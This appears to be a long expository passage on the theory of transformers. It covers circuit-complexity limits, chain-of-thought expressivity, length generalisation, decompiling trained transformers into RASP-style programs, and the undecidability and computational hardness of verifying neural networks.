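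The proof uses linear temporal logic, in which the formula "b since #" is true at a position if there is an earlier # and every symbol in between is a b. One attention head can check this by attending to the nearest earlier position that doesn't hold a b and testing whether it holds a #. In the other direction, these transformers can produce only finitely many activation values across inputs of all lengths, so logical formulas can describe every value.

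Small changes to the assumptions change which languages the model can recognise. If each position can also attend to itself, as in standard transformers, the model can no longer tell a symbol from an immediate repetition of it, so it can't recognise (ab)\*. If the tokens carry sine waves of their position with rational frequencies, the model can recognise exactly the regular languages in AC⁰. This adds (aa)\*, because the position of the last symbol shows whether the length is even, but not the language of strings with an odd number of 1s. Adding a layer always lets the model recognise more languages. With attention only to earlier positions and ties going to the rightmost, k + 1 layers can recognise the strings that contain k + 1 a's in a row once every c is removed, but k layers cannot.

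None of this applies to softmax attention. A softmax transformer can recognise strings with an odd number of 1s, but Yang and colleagues cite experiments in which training fails to produce one that does. They argue that hard attention is the more realistic model in this respect.

### Composing permutations of five objects

An analyst can apply the TC⁰ bound to the task of finding the final order of five objects after n permutations. This task is in NC¹ because a circuit can combine the permutations in about log n rounds, using the associative method described earlier. David Barrington proved in 1986 that the task is also complete for NC¹, meaning that very simple circuits can translate every other problem in NC¹ into it.

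The proof turns logic gates into permutations. Take two permutations that each move all five places in a cycle:

α: 1 → 2 → 3 → 4 → 5 → 1
β: 1 → 3 → 5 → 4 → 2 → 1

For two bits x and y, apply α if x = 1, then β if y = 1, then undo α if x = 1, then undo β if y = 1. If x = 0, only β and its reversal remain, and they cancel. If y = 0, the same happens with α. If both bits are 1, the result is the cycle 1 → 3 → 2 → 5 → 4 → 1. These four steps compute x AND y, with "no change" for 0 and a cycle for 1.

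The result is again a cycle of all five places, so it can replace α or β in a larger AND. A NOT needs only one more fixed permutation, which can be merged into the step before it. A circuit of depth d becomes a sequence of at most about 4ᵈ permutations, and this length is polynomial in n when d is proportional to log n. With three objects, the construction fails at the second level, because the four-step combination always gives a rotation or no change, and rotations of three objects cancel when combined in the same way. With four objects, it fails one level later.

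If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no transformer with a fixed number of layers and log precision can compose sequences of permutations of five objects at every length. If one could, every problem in NC¹ would be in TC⁰.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have settled whether they differ. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) describes the task as only believed to lie outside TC⁰. AI systems have proved several famous lower bounds since then. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, which implies that the permanent has no polynomial-size circuits made of additions and multiplications. But the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that such circuits may be much weaker than Boolean ones and that the proof gives no technique for separating the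 traditional classes.

Experts disagree about how fast this will change. A more famous question is P versus NP, where P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. Fortnow expects no proof within a lifetime (*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, 2026), but Aaronson feels that one is not far off (*HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, 2026).

Suppose a transformer gives the right order for every tested sequence of up to 100 permutations. If the classes differ, its method must fail at some length, so it can't be implementing the automaton that updates the order one permutation at a time. An analyst should look instead for a method that works up to a length that depends on the number of layers, or for a shortcut that gets only part of the answer right. Li and colleagues found the first kind in their models, some of which combined it with a parity shortcut.

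The theorem doesn't give the sequence length at which a model fails. With the associative method, 20 layers would be enough to compose about a million permutations, so a deep model might never reach its limit in practice. Learning a shortcut also doesn't prove that the architecture kept a model from learning the full computation. Composing permutations of four objects is in TC⁰, so the bound does not rule it out, yet Zhang and Li's transformer still learned little more than parity on long sequences of these permutations.

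### Written intermediate steps

A language model can write out intermediate steps, often called a chain of thought, before it answers. Each token it writes becomes part of its input, so the proof of the TC⁰ bound no longer applies. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, work out how the model's power depends on the number of steps it may write for an input of n tokens:

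| Written steps | What the transformers can recognise |
|---|---|
| None | Only languages in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | Only languages that a Turing machine can decide with memory proportional to log n |
| Proportional to n | Every regular language, but nothing outside the context-sensitive languages, a much larger class |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |

A number of steps proportional to n is therefore enough to compose permutations of five objects. The upper limits hold for log-precision transformers in general. The positive results assume a head that divides its attention equally among the highest-scoring positions, a mask that hides the current position, and a slightly generalised layer normalisation that can act on part of a vector.

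To simulate a Turing machine, the transformer writes one token per step, which records the new state, the symbol written and the head's move. It never writes down the tape. To find the symbol under the head, it has to work out where the head is now and when the head was last there. Attention can average all the moves so far, but at step i this gives the head's position divided by i, so the same position yields different numbers at different steps. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with layer normalisation. From x/i and 1/i, they form the vector

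(x/i, 1/i, −x/i, −1/i)

and rescale it to length 1. For x = 3, the vector is (0.3, 0.1, −0.3, −0.1) at step 10 and (0.15, 0.05, −0.15, −0.05) at step 20. After rescaling, both are (3, 1, −3, −1)/√20. The dot product of two rescaled vectors is 1 exactly when the positions are equal, so attention can find the earlier visit.

Written steps can also replace circuit depth. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a transformer of constant depth and constant precision can simulate any circuit with T(n) gates by writing T(n) steps, for any polynomial T. Later gates can read the values already written, so each step needs only enough depth to compute one gate. The dimension of the vectors in this construction grows in proportion to log n. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) shows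 how a transformer can simulate Turing machines with every weight equal to −1, 0 or 1, but its number of layers and its width both grow with the logarithm of the maximum number of machine steps.

All earlier proofs that transformers with written steps are Turing complete used some form of hard attention, because it is unclear how softmax could pick out the tape head's position exactly. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by simulating a machine with counters instead of a tape, which is just as powerful. The machine only has to change its counters by fixed amounts and compare them with zero. If the written tokens record these changes, a softmax attention head can average the changes to one counter, and the average is positive exactly when the counter is positive.

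Their theorem assumes that attention scores are multiplied by log n and that some neurons can jump from 0 to 1, which ReLU networks can only approximate. It covers every Turing-recognisable language whose strings use only one letter, or in which the order of the letters doesn't matter. For other languages, the model also needs relative positional encodings, which adjust attention scores according to the relative position of two tokens. Without them, the construction cannot even recognise palindromes.

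### What training finds

An expressibility theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but not whether training finds them or which method a trained model uses. For example, a model that writes out intermediate steps can decide in at least two ways whether 1101 contains an odd number of 1s. It can write the parity after each bit, as the two-state automaton would: odd, even, even, odd. Kraus and colleagues describe a program that instead alternates between "even" and "odd" until it has written one more word than there are 1s. It writes even, odd, even, odd, and the last word is the answer.

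On this input both methods write four words and give the same answer, but the first has to find the kth bit of the input at the kth step, while the second needs only counts. Retrieving items by position is one of two operations that Kraus and colleagues identify as obstacles to working on inputs longer than those seen in training; the other is copying arbitrary strings.

Kraus and colleagues study which problems a transformer can learn from short inputs and still solve correctly on longer ones. Their idealised learner picks the simplest transformer that fits all the training data up to some length. They prove that, with a fixed vocabulary and standard positional encodings, this learner can be guaranteed to generalise to arbitrarily longer inputs only on problems in TC⁰, even if the model writes intermediate steps. For any problem outside TC⁰, there is a way to set the test length based on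 the training length so that the learner fails at arbitrarily large training lengths. The learner therefore has no such guarantee on most of the additional problems that intermediate steps let transformers solve in theory.

If TC⁰ includes non-uniform circuit families, this result does not contradict Jiang and colleagues, who prove Turing completeness for models that do generalise in this sense. When only the number of each letter matters, there are only polynomially many different inputs of each length, so a separate circuit for each length can store all the answers in a table, however hard they are to compute.

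To get beyond TC⁰, Kraus and colleagues let the vocabulary grow with the problem. They give each tape cell its own "signpost" token and record changes to a cell's content instead of the content itself. If a cell starts at 0 and the text records the changes 0→1, 1→0 and 0→1, there are two changes to 1 and one away from it, so the cell now holds 1. The model can find this by counting, without locating the latest entry. With this format, the idealised learner can learn to simulate any Turing machine, and the text is only a constant factor longer than the machine's running time. Small transformers trained from scratch on parity, Boolean formulas and permutations didn't generalise to longer problems with ordinary written steps, but they did better with signposts and recorded changes. Similar formats also helped existing language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

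In practice, networks are trained by gradient descent, which is harder to analyse than an idealised learner. Huang and colleagues prove that it can train a one-layer softmax transformer to solve NC¹-complete problems by writing out intermediate steps. In their task, the model receives clauses such as b = +a, c = −b and a = −1, and has to work out the value of each variable in turn. In the general version, the values are states and the signs are actions that change them.

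How far the model generalises depends on how many actions lead from one state to another. If the state is the full order of five objects, exactly one permutation leads from any order to any other. A model trained on short problems then solves much longer ones, up to length dᶜ for some constant c between 0 and 1, where d is the longest length the setting allows. If the state is only the place of one object, 24 of the 120 permutations move it from a given place to another. The model's attention is then less concentrated on the relevant clauses, and the proof guarantees generalisation only to a constant multiple of the training length. The model therefore generalises less well when tracking one object than when tracking all five, although tracking one requires less information.

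Self-training can close this gap. The model solves the longest problems it can, trains on its own solutions, and can then solve problems twice as long. After about log d rounds, it can solve problems of length d. The limit d also makes this result consistent with that of Kraus and colleagues, because the proof doesn't extend to unlimited lengths with a fixed vocabulary. A longer chain of clauses needs more variable names, which serve much the same purpose as signposts.

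## Translating networks into programs and back

A finite automaton or a short Python program can describe how a recurrent network updates its hidden vector. Transformers have no such update, so researchers describe them in languages whose operations act on whole sequences, as attention does.

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, whose method for extracting automata appeared earlier, introduced the first of these languages in *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021). Its name, RASP, stands for Restricted Access Sequence Processing. A RASP program can find the most frequent letter in a string of a's, b's and c's:

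everywhere = select(1, 1, ==)
shareA = aggregate(everywhere, 1 if token is "a", otherwise 0)
shareB = aggregate(everywhere, 1 if token is "b", otherwise 0)
shareC = aggregate(everywhere, 1 if token is "c", otherwise 0)
answer = the letter with the largest share

The select operation takes a key and a query from each pair of positions, applies a test to them and returns a table of true and false values. Here it compares 1 with 1 for every pair, so every position selects all positions, including itself. For each position, the aggregate operation then averages the values at the selected positions. On the string "bacaa", the shares of a, b and c are 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5, and the answer is "a".

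A stricter test, such as "key < query", selects fewer positions. Suppose the keys are 0, 1, 2 and the queries are 1, 0, 2. The query 1 selects only the first position, the query 0 selects nothing, and the query 2 selects the first two positions. Aggregating the values 10, 20, 30 with the resulting table gives 10, 0, 15.

*Tracr* (2023) describes how these operations roughly correspond to the parts of a transformer. A select and an aggregate together correspond to an attention head. Operations that treat each position separately, such as picking the largest share, correspond to the ReLU network in each layer (often called the MLP, for multilayer perceptron). The program's variables correspond to the contents of the residual stream.

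Tracr is a compiler that turns a RASP program into transformer weights. Researchers can test interpretability methods on the compiled transformers because they already know the program each one implements. Several groups have since tried to recover the programs from compiled transformers. This is easier than recovering a program from a trained transformer, whose weights need not correspond to any program.

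### Counting programs and longer inputs

C-RASP, a later dialect, replaces averages with counts. A program is a list of rules that a computer evaluates at every position, and #φ is the number of positions so far where φ is true. Rules can add, subtract and compare counts, and can combine true and false values with "and", "or" and "not". Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*, give a program for balanced brackets that amounts to this:

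opens = #"["
closes = #"]"
bad = opens < closes
accept = (#bad = 0) and (opens = closes)

| Input so far | opens | closes | bad | #bad | accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [ | 1 | 0 | no | 0 | no |
| [] | 1 | 1 | no | 0 | yes |
| []] | 1 | 2 | yes | 1 | no |
| []][ | 2 | 2 | no | 1 | no |

The program needs no stack because, with just one kind of bracket, it only has to track the depth. Some versions of C-RASP can also count only within a window of nearby positions, or test a position's remainder after division, for example to check whether the position is even. No C-RASP program can decide whether a string contains an odd number of 1s.

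Researchers use these languages to predict length generalisation, which means staying correct on inputs longer than any seen in training. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) conjectures that transformers tend to generalise to longer inputs on tasks that a short program solves at every length. It lists such programs for counting, finding the most frequent token and copying a string without repeated tokens. In 2025, Xinting Huang, Andy Yang and others gave a formal version of the conjecture, in which transformers generalise on exactly the tasks that have a C-RASP program.

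The formal version no longer requires the program to be short, and Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, describe a case where this matters. Take the strings that contain an even number of a's and at most 2k of them. For any fixed k, C-RASP can express this as

#a = 0 or #a = 2 or … or #a = 2k

Yet transformers fail to generalise on this task even when the limit is about 50 a's.

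Zetzsche and colleagues attribute the failure to the program's length. For two restricted forms of C-RASP, they prove that the number of training examples an idealised learner needs is at most exponential in the length of the shortest program. The program above has k + 1 parts, so the bound is exponential in k. The test #a > k needs only the roughly log k binary digits of k, so its bound is polynomial in k. In their experiments, transformers generalised almost perfectly on #a > k and poorly on the parity task. The bound is an upper limit, so the parity task may need fewer examples.

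For unrestricted C-RASP, no algorithm can compute a bound on the necessary training length from the program's length. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) proves that such a bound is computable exactly when an algorithm can decide whether two programs accept the same strings. For one direction, if we could compute a length N such that any two different programs of a given size disagree on some string no longer than N, we could decide whether two programs are equivalent by running both on all strings up to length N. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) shows that no algorithm can decide equivalence for C-RASP, so the necessary training length grows faster than any computable function of program size. For transformers with fixed precision, which correspond to one of the restricted forms, the necessary length is at most exponential. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds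 for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) concludes that C-RASP is too broad a class for bounds of this kind.

Even a perfect match between short programs and length generalisation would leave open whether the trained transformers run those programs.

### An exact translation

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, tried to decompile trained transformers, that is, to recover a readable program from their weights. Their target language, D-RASP, uses softmax weights where RASP uses true and false. A D-RASP program starts with two variables at each position i, both vectors with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. The 1 in tᵢ marks the token at that position, and the 1 in pᵢ marks the position's number.

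The translation relies on the residual stream being a sum. In a transformer like GPT-2, the vector at position i starts as xᵢ = E tᵢ + P pᵢ, where E holds the token embeddings and P the position embeddings. Leaving out the constant factor, an attention score then splits into four terms:

(Q xᵢ) · (K xⱼ) = tᵢᵀ(EᵀQᵀKE)tⱼ + tᵢᵀ(EᵀQᵀKP)pⱼ + pᵢᵀ(PᵀQᵀKE)tⱼ + pᵢᵀ(PᵀQᵀKP)pⱼ

Each term becomes one "select" line. The rows and columns of the matrix in its brackets are tokens or positions, so a person can read it. In the first matrix, the entry in row "a" and column "b" is the score an "a" assigns to an earlier "b". Two "aggregate" lines then average the tokens and the positions using the combined weights. The MLP becomes an element-wise operation, for now a copy of the original function. The same steps translate the next layer, with more variables. Finally, each variable adds to the next-token scores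 through its own matrix, in a "project" line.

Layer normalisation gets in the way because it divides the vector by its standard deviation, which depends on all the variables together. The scores then no longer split into separate terms. Huang and colleagues therefore assume that a fixed scale γ′ can replace the division:

N(x) = γ′ · (x − mean(x)) + β

They prove that if this holds exactly, the D-RASP program computes the same function as the transformer. They cite experiments in which language models, after some fine-tuning, worked almost as well with this linear version. The number of lines in the program doesn't depend on the width of the transformer's vectors, whereas earlier translations into logic usually needed a formula for every coordinate.

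The number of lines grows exponentially with depth. Each head produces an averaged copy of every existing variable, so a layer with four heads turns n variables into 5n. Huang and colleagues also try to split each MLP into functions of one variable each, which doubles the number of variables. The two starting variables become 20 after one layer, then 200, 2,000 and 20,000. Each head also needs a select line for every pair of variables. The fourth layer starts with 2,000 variables, so it needs 4 × 2,000² = 16 million select lines. The whole program for a model with four layers of four heads has 16,201,616 lines. By the same count, a GPT-2 model with 12 layers of 12 heads would give about 6 × 10³² lines.

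### Pruning the program

To avoid writing out the whole program, Huang and colleagues prune it in three stages. The first stage works on connections between components, such as the one from a head to a later MLP, because each connection stands for many lines of the program. Every connection has an adjustable probability of staying. If it goes, a learned constant that is the same for all inputs replaces its signal. Gradient descent adjusts the probabilities and constants to minimise

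(difference from the original model's predictions) + λ · (expected number of connections)

The same training fits the fixed scales that replace layer normalisation. The next stage splits the surviving connections into separate paths through the network and prunes these paths. The last stage prunes individual select lines. A larger λ gives a shorter program that matches the model less closely, so trying many values produces a range of programs to choose from.

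The researchers then tried to replace what was left with ready-made operations from a library, such as a matrix that selects keys equal to the query, or a function that keeps only a vector's largest entry. This worked for 34% of the select operations in the published programs, 30% of the project operations and 19% of the MLP operations. For the rest, they pushed the matrices towards zeros and whole numbers, and worked out what the functions do from sample inputs and outputs. Reading such a program still takes some interpretation.

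They measure success by match accuracy, the share of inputs on which the program makes the same prediction as the model at every position that counted in training. Decompilation succeeds if some program reaches 90%, a threshold they say they chose by common sense. They then keep the shortest such program.

### Which models became programs

Huang and colleagues trained small transformers, with one to four layers, on inputs of up to 50 tokens. A model generalised if it was right on at least 90% of inputs with 101 to 150 tokens. For each task, they kept the model that generalised best:

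| Tasks | Generalised | Of these, decompiled | Did not generalise | Of these, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The three algorithmic failures were parity, binary addition and copying strings with repeated symbols.

Pruning made some programs much shorter. Huang and colleagues trained a one-layer and a four-layer model to find the most frequent letter. The exact translations had 56 and 16,201,616 lines, respectively, and pruning reduced both to the same three-line program. The program averages all the tokens so far to get each letter's share, uses these shares as scores for the letters, and applies softmax. Ten one-layer models trained from different random starting weights all produced this program too, although their pruned connections formed seven different patterns.

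The linear version of layer normalisation failed for all five formal languages on which models generalised but resisted decompilation. These failures probably reflect the method more than the models. Decompilation worked for brackets nested at most two, four or twelve deep but failed for depth three, which hardly calls for a different kind of computation. C-RASP can express all but one of the five languages, the exception being strings of 0s, 1s and 2s with only 2s after the last 0. The model still scored 100% on long inputs in that language, perhaps because the random test strings were too easy.

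Some models can also be decompiled even though they don't generalise. Huang and colleagues trained ten models per task from different random starts. On a task that interleaves three majority votes, they decompiled two models that did not perform well enough on long inputs to count as generalising. On copying in reverse, they decompiled nine models, although only eight generalised.

A model that fails on long inputs may also be hard to decompile simply because its mistakes there follow no pattern. To test this, the researchers took six models that were nearly perfect up to length 50 and poor beyond 100, and required the program to match the model only up to length 50. Three of the six could then be decompiled. The other three still could not, so the method these models use seems to be complicated even on inputs they handle well.

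### A copying program

One of the clearest programs comes from a model with two layers of one head each, which copies a list of distinct numbers. In simplified notation:

before = select(query: position, key: position, key = query − 1)
previous = aggregate(before, token)
match = select(query: token, key: previous, key = query)
next = aggregate(match, token)
prediction = softmax(next + a bias towards the end marker)

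The first two lines, which come from the first layer's head, store the preceding token at each position. For the input 14, 23, 6, 9, followed by a separator, this gives:

| Token | Stored previous token |
|---|---|
| 14 | start marker |
| 23 | 14 |
| 6 | 23 |
| 9 | 6 |
| separator | 9 |

The second head searches the right-hand column for the current token and returns the token on the left. At the separator, a special rule makes it search for the start marker, so the model writes 14. It then searches for 14 and writes 23, searches for 23 and writes 6, and searches for 6 and writes 9. When it searches for 9, it finds only the separator. This doesn't raise the score of any number, so the bias makes the model write the end marker.

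The program also shows why the numbers have to be distinct. If 23 occurred twice, two rows would match and the head would average their tokens. A model trained on lists in which only pairs of neighbouring tokens are unique matched the last two tokens instead. At one point in training, it did this by adding the scores of two separate comparisons. The final model combined three tokens in an MLP, with practically the same accuracy.

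Without anyone specifying what to look for, the method found an attention head that searches for an earlier occurrence of the current token and retrieves what followed it. Large language models also contain such heads, which researchers call induction heads.

The program for brackets nested up to four deep shows how attention can count even though it only averages. Each input has one start marker, so the marker's share of the tokens equals one token's share. After three opening brackets and one closing bracket, opening brackets make up 3/5 of the tokens, closing brackets 1/5, and the start marker 1/5. The difference between the two bracket shares is 2/5, which is twice the start marker's share, so the depth is 2. The model allows another opening bracket if the difference is less than four times the start marker's share.

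### What a 90% match establishes

The translation theorem is universal, but it covers only the unpruned program and assumes that layer normalisation is exactly linear. The only evidence for the pruned program is a test on random inputs of up to 150 tokens, where the average match was 95%. The last simplification step lowered the match to 80% and 86% for two of the thirteen algorithmic programs, though both tasks have another program that stayed above 90%.

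A mismatch between the program and the model can come from an error in the model. The three-line program from the one-layer model gave the right letter on practically all test inputs and matched the model on 99% of them, so most of the disagreements were probably the model's errors. The model approximates the short program, as the untidy network approximates the maximum.

Matching outputs are also weak evidence about the method a network uses. The transformers that Sun and Toneva built from six different solutions to one task were all at least 96% accurate, so comparing outputs alone could hardly have distinguished the six methods. Huang and colleagues have better evidence, because they obtained each program by cutting down the model's own computation. But they also retrained parts of it, including constants, MLPs and some matrices, which could have supplied some of the solution. The failures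 are evidence against this, because retraining that could solve the tasks by itself should have produced matching programs for more of the models that didn't generalise.

The usual search for circuits finds the important connections for one type of input. A program has the advantage of covering inputs of every length. On its project page, *Decompiling Transformers*, LaCoCo Lab stresses that the extracted algorithms aren't tied to particular prompt templates.

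Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model is a short program, because its training data is too varied, covering grammar and world knowledge as well as algorithmic tasks. They hope that language models contain short sub-programs for individual tasks, and point to induction heads as a sign. They haven't tested this idea, and their method covers only models that encode positions as GPT-2 does, which most current language models don't. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Bakalova (2026) limits the positive answer to small models and simple tasks.

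### Starting from the program

Another approach is to restrict the transformer before training so that it can always be converted into a program afterward. In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen designed a modified transformer that learns by gradient descent and is then automatically converted into a discrete program that people can read.

Jiang and colleagues know of no restriction that would produce C-RASP programs in this way, so they leave out the transformer and search for the program directly. Their search uses simulated annealing. It makes a small random change to one rule, such as swapping "and" for "or", and gives the new program a penalty:

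1000 · (misclassified examples) + 200 · (unused rules) + 100 · (program size)

If the penalty falls or stays the same, the search keeps the change. If it rises by Δ, the search keeps the change with probability exp(−Δ/T), where the "temperature" T mostly falls over time.

Given 1,000 labelled strings of up to 100 symbols for each language, the search found programs that classified all training and test strings correctly for 13 of 18 languages. For parity and three other languages that C-RASP cannot express, its programs classified at most about 83% of the training strings correctly.

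To prove how a C-RASP program behaves on strings of every length, Jiang and colleagues translate it into Lustre, a language for control software in which each variable is an endless stream of values. A count such as #bad becomes a running total that increases by 1 whenever "bad" is true. Kind2, a verifier for Lustre programs, then tries to prove that the program meets a requirement, and otherwise looks for a string on which the program violates it. The search adds that string to its examples and starts again. The loop may never finish, because no algorithm can decide whether every C-RASP program meets such a requirement, so the researchers stopped it after 300 seconds.

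One of the loop's two tasks was to take a correct program and find a smaller one that accepts exactly the same strings. It succeeded, with a proof, for 15 of the 18 languages. The counterexamples helped with the language of strings that contain at least one *a*. Searching from examples alone had reached only about 93% on this language, but the loop found a provably correct program after six rounds.

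The other task was to learn a program from labelled examples and a partial specification, and to prove that it accepts nothing the specification forbids. This succeeded for 11 languages, but a program could meet that requirement and still reject strings that it should accept. Both tasks failed for brackets nested up to three or twelve deep, and for the most complex of three languages that require certain letters to appear in a given order. The programs that Jiang and colleagues list for their benchmarks are small, with at most about 20 rules.

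These proofs concern programs that did not come from transformers. The programs that Huang and colleagues extract from transformers have no such proofs, but some of them could be given one, because Huang and colleagues prove that one part of D-RASP defines exactly the same functions as C-RASP. That part leaves out position variables, rounds every intermediate result, and restricts the numbers that the matrices may contain. In principle, one could translate an extracted program of this kind into C-RASP and pass it to Kind2. A proof would then hold for the program on every input, but it would apply to the transformer only on inputs where the program and the transformer give the same output.

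## Questions about networks that are undecidable or intractable

No algorithm can check every C-RASP program. Similarly, some questions about networks are undecidable, and others are decidable but take far too long to answer. People sometimes conclude, usually from Rice's theorem, that nobody can prove how a neural network will behave.

### Rice's theorem

According to Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the function that program computes has a given non-trivial property. A property is non-trivial if some programs compute functions that have it and others don't. The theorem covers properties such as returning 0 on every input, but not having fewer than 100 lines, because a long program and a short one can compute the same function.

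The proof relies on the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program stops on a given input. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm solves it. If an algorithm H solved it, one could write a program D that takes any program p and uses H to check whether p stops when given its own text as input. D then loops forever if p stops, and stops if p doesn't. Given its own text, D would stop exactly when it doesn't stop, so H cannot exist.

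Now suppose an algorithm R decides some non-trivial property:

1. Assume that a program that never answers lacks the property. (If it has the property, the same proof works for the opposite property.)
2. Choose a program G that has the property.
3. For any program M and input w, write a new program. On input x, it runs M on w, ignores the result, and then runs G on x.
4. If M stops on w, the new program computes the same function as G and has the property. If M never stops, the new program never answers and lacks the property.
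5. R's answer about the new program therefore reveals whether M stops on w. That would solve the halting problem, so R cannot exist.

The theorem does not apply to questions with a step limit. For example, one can find out whether M stops on w within a million steps by running it for that many steps.

### The argument that networks cannot be verified

The argument against verification has four steps:

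1. Neural networks are Turing complete, so for every Turing machine there is a network that simulates it.
2. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm decides a non-trivial behavioural property for every Turing machine.
3. So no algorithm decides such a property for every neural network.
4. Therefore nobody can verify that a particular deployed network behaves as required.

Step 1 holds for recurrent networks with exact arithmetic, and for transformers that may write any number of intermediate steps. But a particular trained network may not have the weights that such a simulation requires. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm add, in *A Universal Uniform Approximation Theorem for Neural Networks*, that such simulations concern only inputs that encode a computation. Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2 because an algorithm can construct the network from the machine.

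Step 4 does not follow from step 3. Rice's theorem rules out a single method that gives the right answer for every network, but it allows proofs about individual networks. The first section contains one such proof, that a small network computes the maximum of any two real numbers. The theorem also allows a verifier that proves the claim for some networks, finds counterexamples for others and returns no answer for the rest. The programming language C is Turing complete in the same idealised sense, yet engineers have proved that seL4, an operating-system kernel written mostly in C, meets its specification. However, they designed the kernel with that proof in mind, and nobody designs trained weights that way.

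Step 1 also fails for deployed networks, which store numbers in a fixed format and read a limited number of tokens. They have finitely many possible inputs, so an algorithm can answer any question about their outputs by trying every input. This remains true when a model reads its own output. If each new token depends only on the last 1,000 tokens, with no randomness, the model must eventually stop or enter a cycle, which a program can detect. The same is true of a recurrent network with finite precision. The argument no longer applies if the model can save files outside its context without limit.

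Trying every input is infeasible. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰⁰ inputs of 1,000 tokens, or about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹. A computer that had tested 10¹⁸ inputs per second since the Big Bang would have tested fewer than 10³⁶ by now, enough to cover all inputs of seven tokens but not of eight. Whether a question is decidable therefore matters less than whether some method can answer it much faster than trying every input.

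### Recurrent networks and the time bound

Suppose a recurrent network accepts a string if its last output is positive. The emptiness problem is to decide whether the network accepts no strings. If accepting stands for a forbidden action, this is a basic safety question. Bollig presents the result that the problem is undecidable for recurrent networks.

No algorithm can decide emptiness, that is, whether a recurrent network with rational weights accepts no strings. The proof uses the stack encodings of Siegelmann and Sontag, which need only rational weights. For any Turing machine, one can build a recurrent network that simulates the machine and ignores which symbols it reads, so that only the length of the input string matters, by setting how long the simulation runs. The network's output becomes positive once the machine has halted, so the network accepts some string exactly if the machine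 halts. An algorithm for emptiness would therefore solve the halting problem.

If a network accepts any string, a program that tries all strings in order of length will eventually find one. But no algorithm can confirm for every network that no such string exists, which is the answer a safety proof needs.

Bournez and colleagues show how the difficulty of a reachability problem depends on the number of steps. Given a ReLU network N of width 4, a starting box, a target box and a time bound T, the problem is to decide whether some vector in the starting box reaches the target box within T applications of N.

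| Time bound | Complexity |
|---|---|
| T written in unary | NP-complete |
| T written in binary | NEXP-complete |
| No bound | Undecidable |

Writing a million in unary takes a million marks, but in binary it takes 20 digits. If T is written in binary, a short instance can therefore cover far more steps. NEXP contains the problems whose yes-answers have certificates that a computer can check in exponential time. NEXP-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, whether or not P equals NP.

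All three hardness proofs use the network whose fourth number is a warning flag for invalid digits. Suppose that the digits 1, 3 identify the machine's starting state and 3, 1 its accepting state. The boxes are then:

| Number | Starting box | Target box |
|---|---|---|
| Left tape | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| State and right tape | 7/16 to 8/16 | 13/16 to 14/16 |
| Working space | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| Warning flag | 0 | 0 |

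The flag never decreases, so a run that ends in the target box has read only valid digits and matches a real run of the machine on some tape. The network can therefore reach the target box if and only if the machine accepts some tape within the time bound. Deciding whether a machine does so is NP-complete if the bound is written in unary and NEXP-complete if it is written in binary. Without a time bound, shrinking the starting box to the single point that encodes an empty tape gives the halting problem.

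The width remains 4 throughout, so Bournez and colleagues conclude that verification gets harder with depth or the number of steps, not with width. Verification is NP-complete even for a single pass through a network of width 4, while width 1 allows a polynomial-time algorithm and width 2 is an open problem. Estimating the smallest possible output to within any error below 1/4 is as hard as exact verification in all three cases.

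### Feedforward networks

Networks with a single hidden layer are already hard to verify. The usual proof starts from 3-SAT, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables makes every clause in a list true. Each clause joins three variables or negated variables with "or", as in "a or not-b or c".

Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, turns such a formula into a network with one input between 0 and 1 for each variable. A variable with input x has the value x, and its negation has the value 1 − x. A clause whose three parts have values v₁, v₂ and v₃ contributes four hidden neurons and adds this to the output:

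⅔ · [ReLU(v₁ − ½) + ReLU(v₂ − ½) + ReLU(v₃ − ½)] − ReLU((v₁ + v₂ + v₃)/3 − ⅓)

| True parts of the clause | Positive term | Negative term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Each true clause adds 1/3 to the output, and each false clause adds nothing. Soltanalian proves that rounding every input to 0 or 1 never lowers the output, so inputs strictly between 0 and 1 cannot raise the maximum. With m clauses, the largest output is therefore m/3 if some assignment satisfies the formula, and at most (m − 1)/3 otherwise. A verifier that can always decide whether the output stays below m/3 can thus solve 3-SAT.

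This construction needs an input for every variable, so networks with few inputs might be easier. A hidden layer of n neurons divides a d-dimensional input space into at most about nᵈ pieces, and a program can check each piece separately. But with 1,000 neurons and 10 inputs, that is about 10³⁰ pieces. We would prefer a method that takes f(d) · Nᶜ steps, where N is the size of the network's description and the exponent c doesn't grow with d. Problems with such a method are called fixed-parameter tractable. For example, a method that took 2ᵈ · n² steps would need about a billion steps for the same network.

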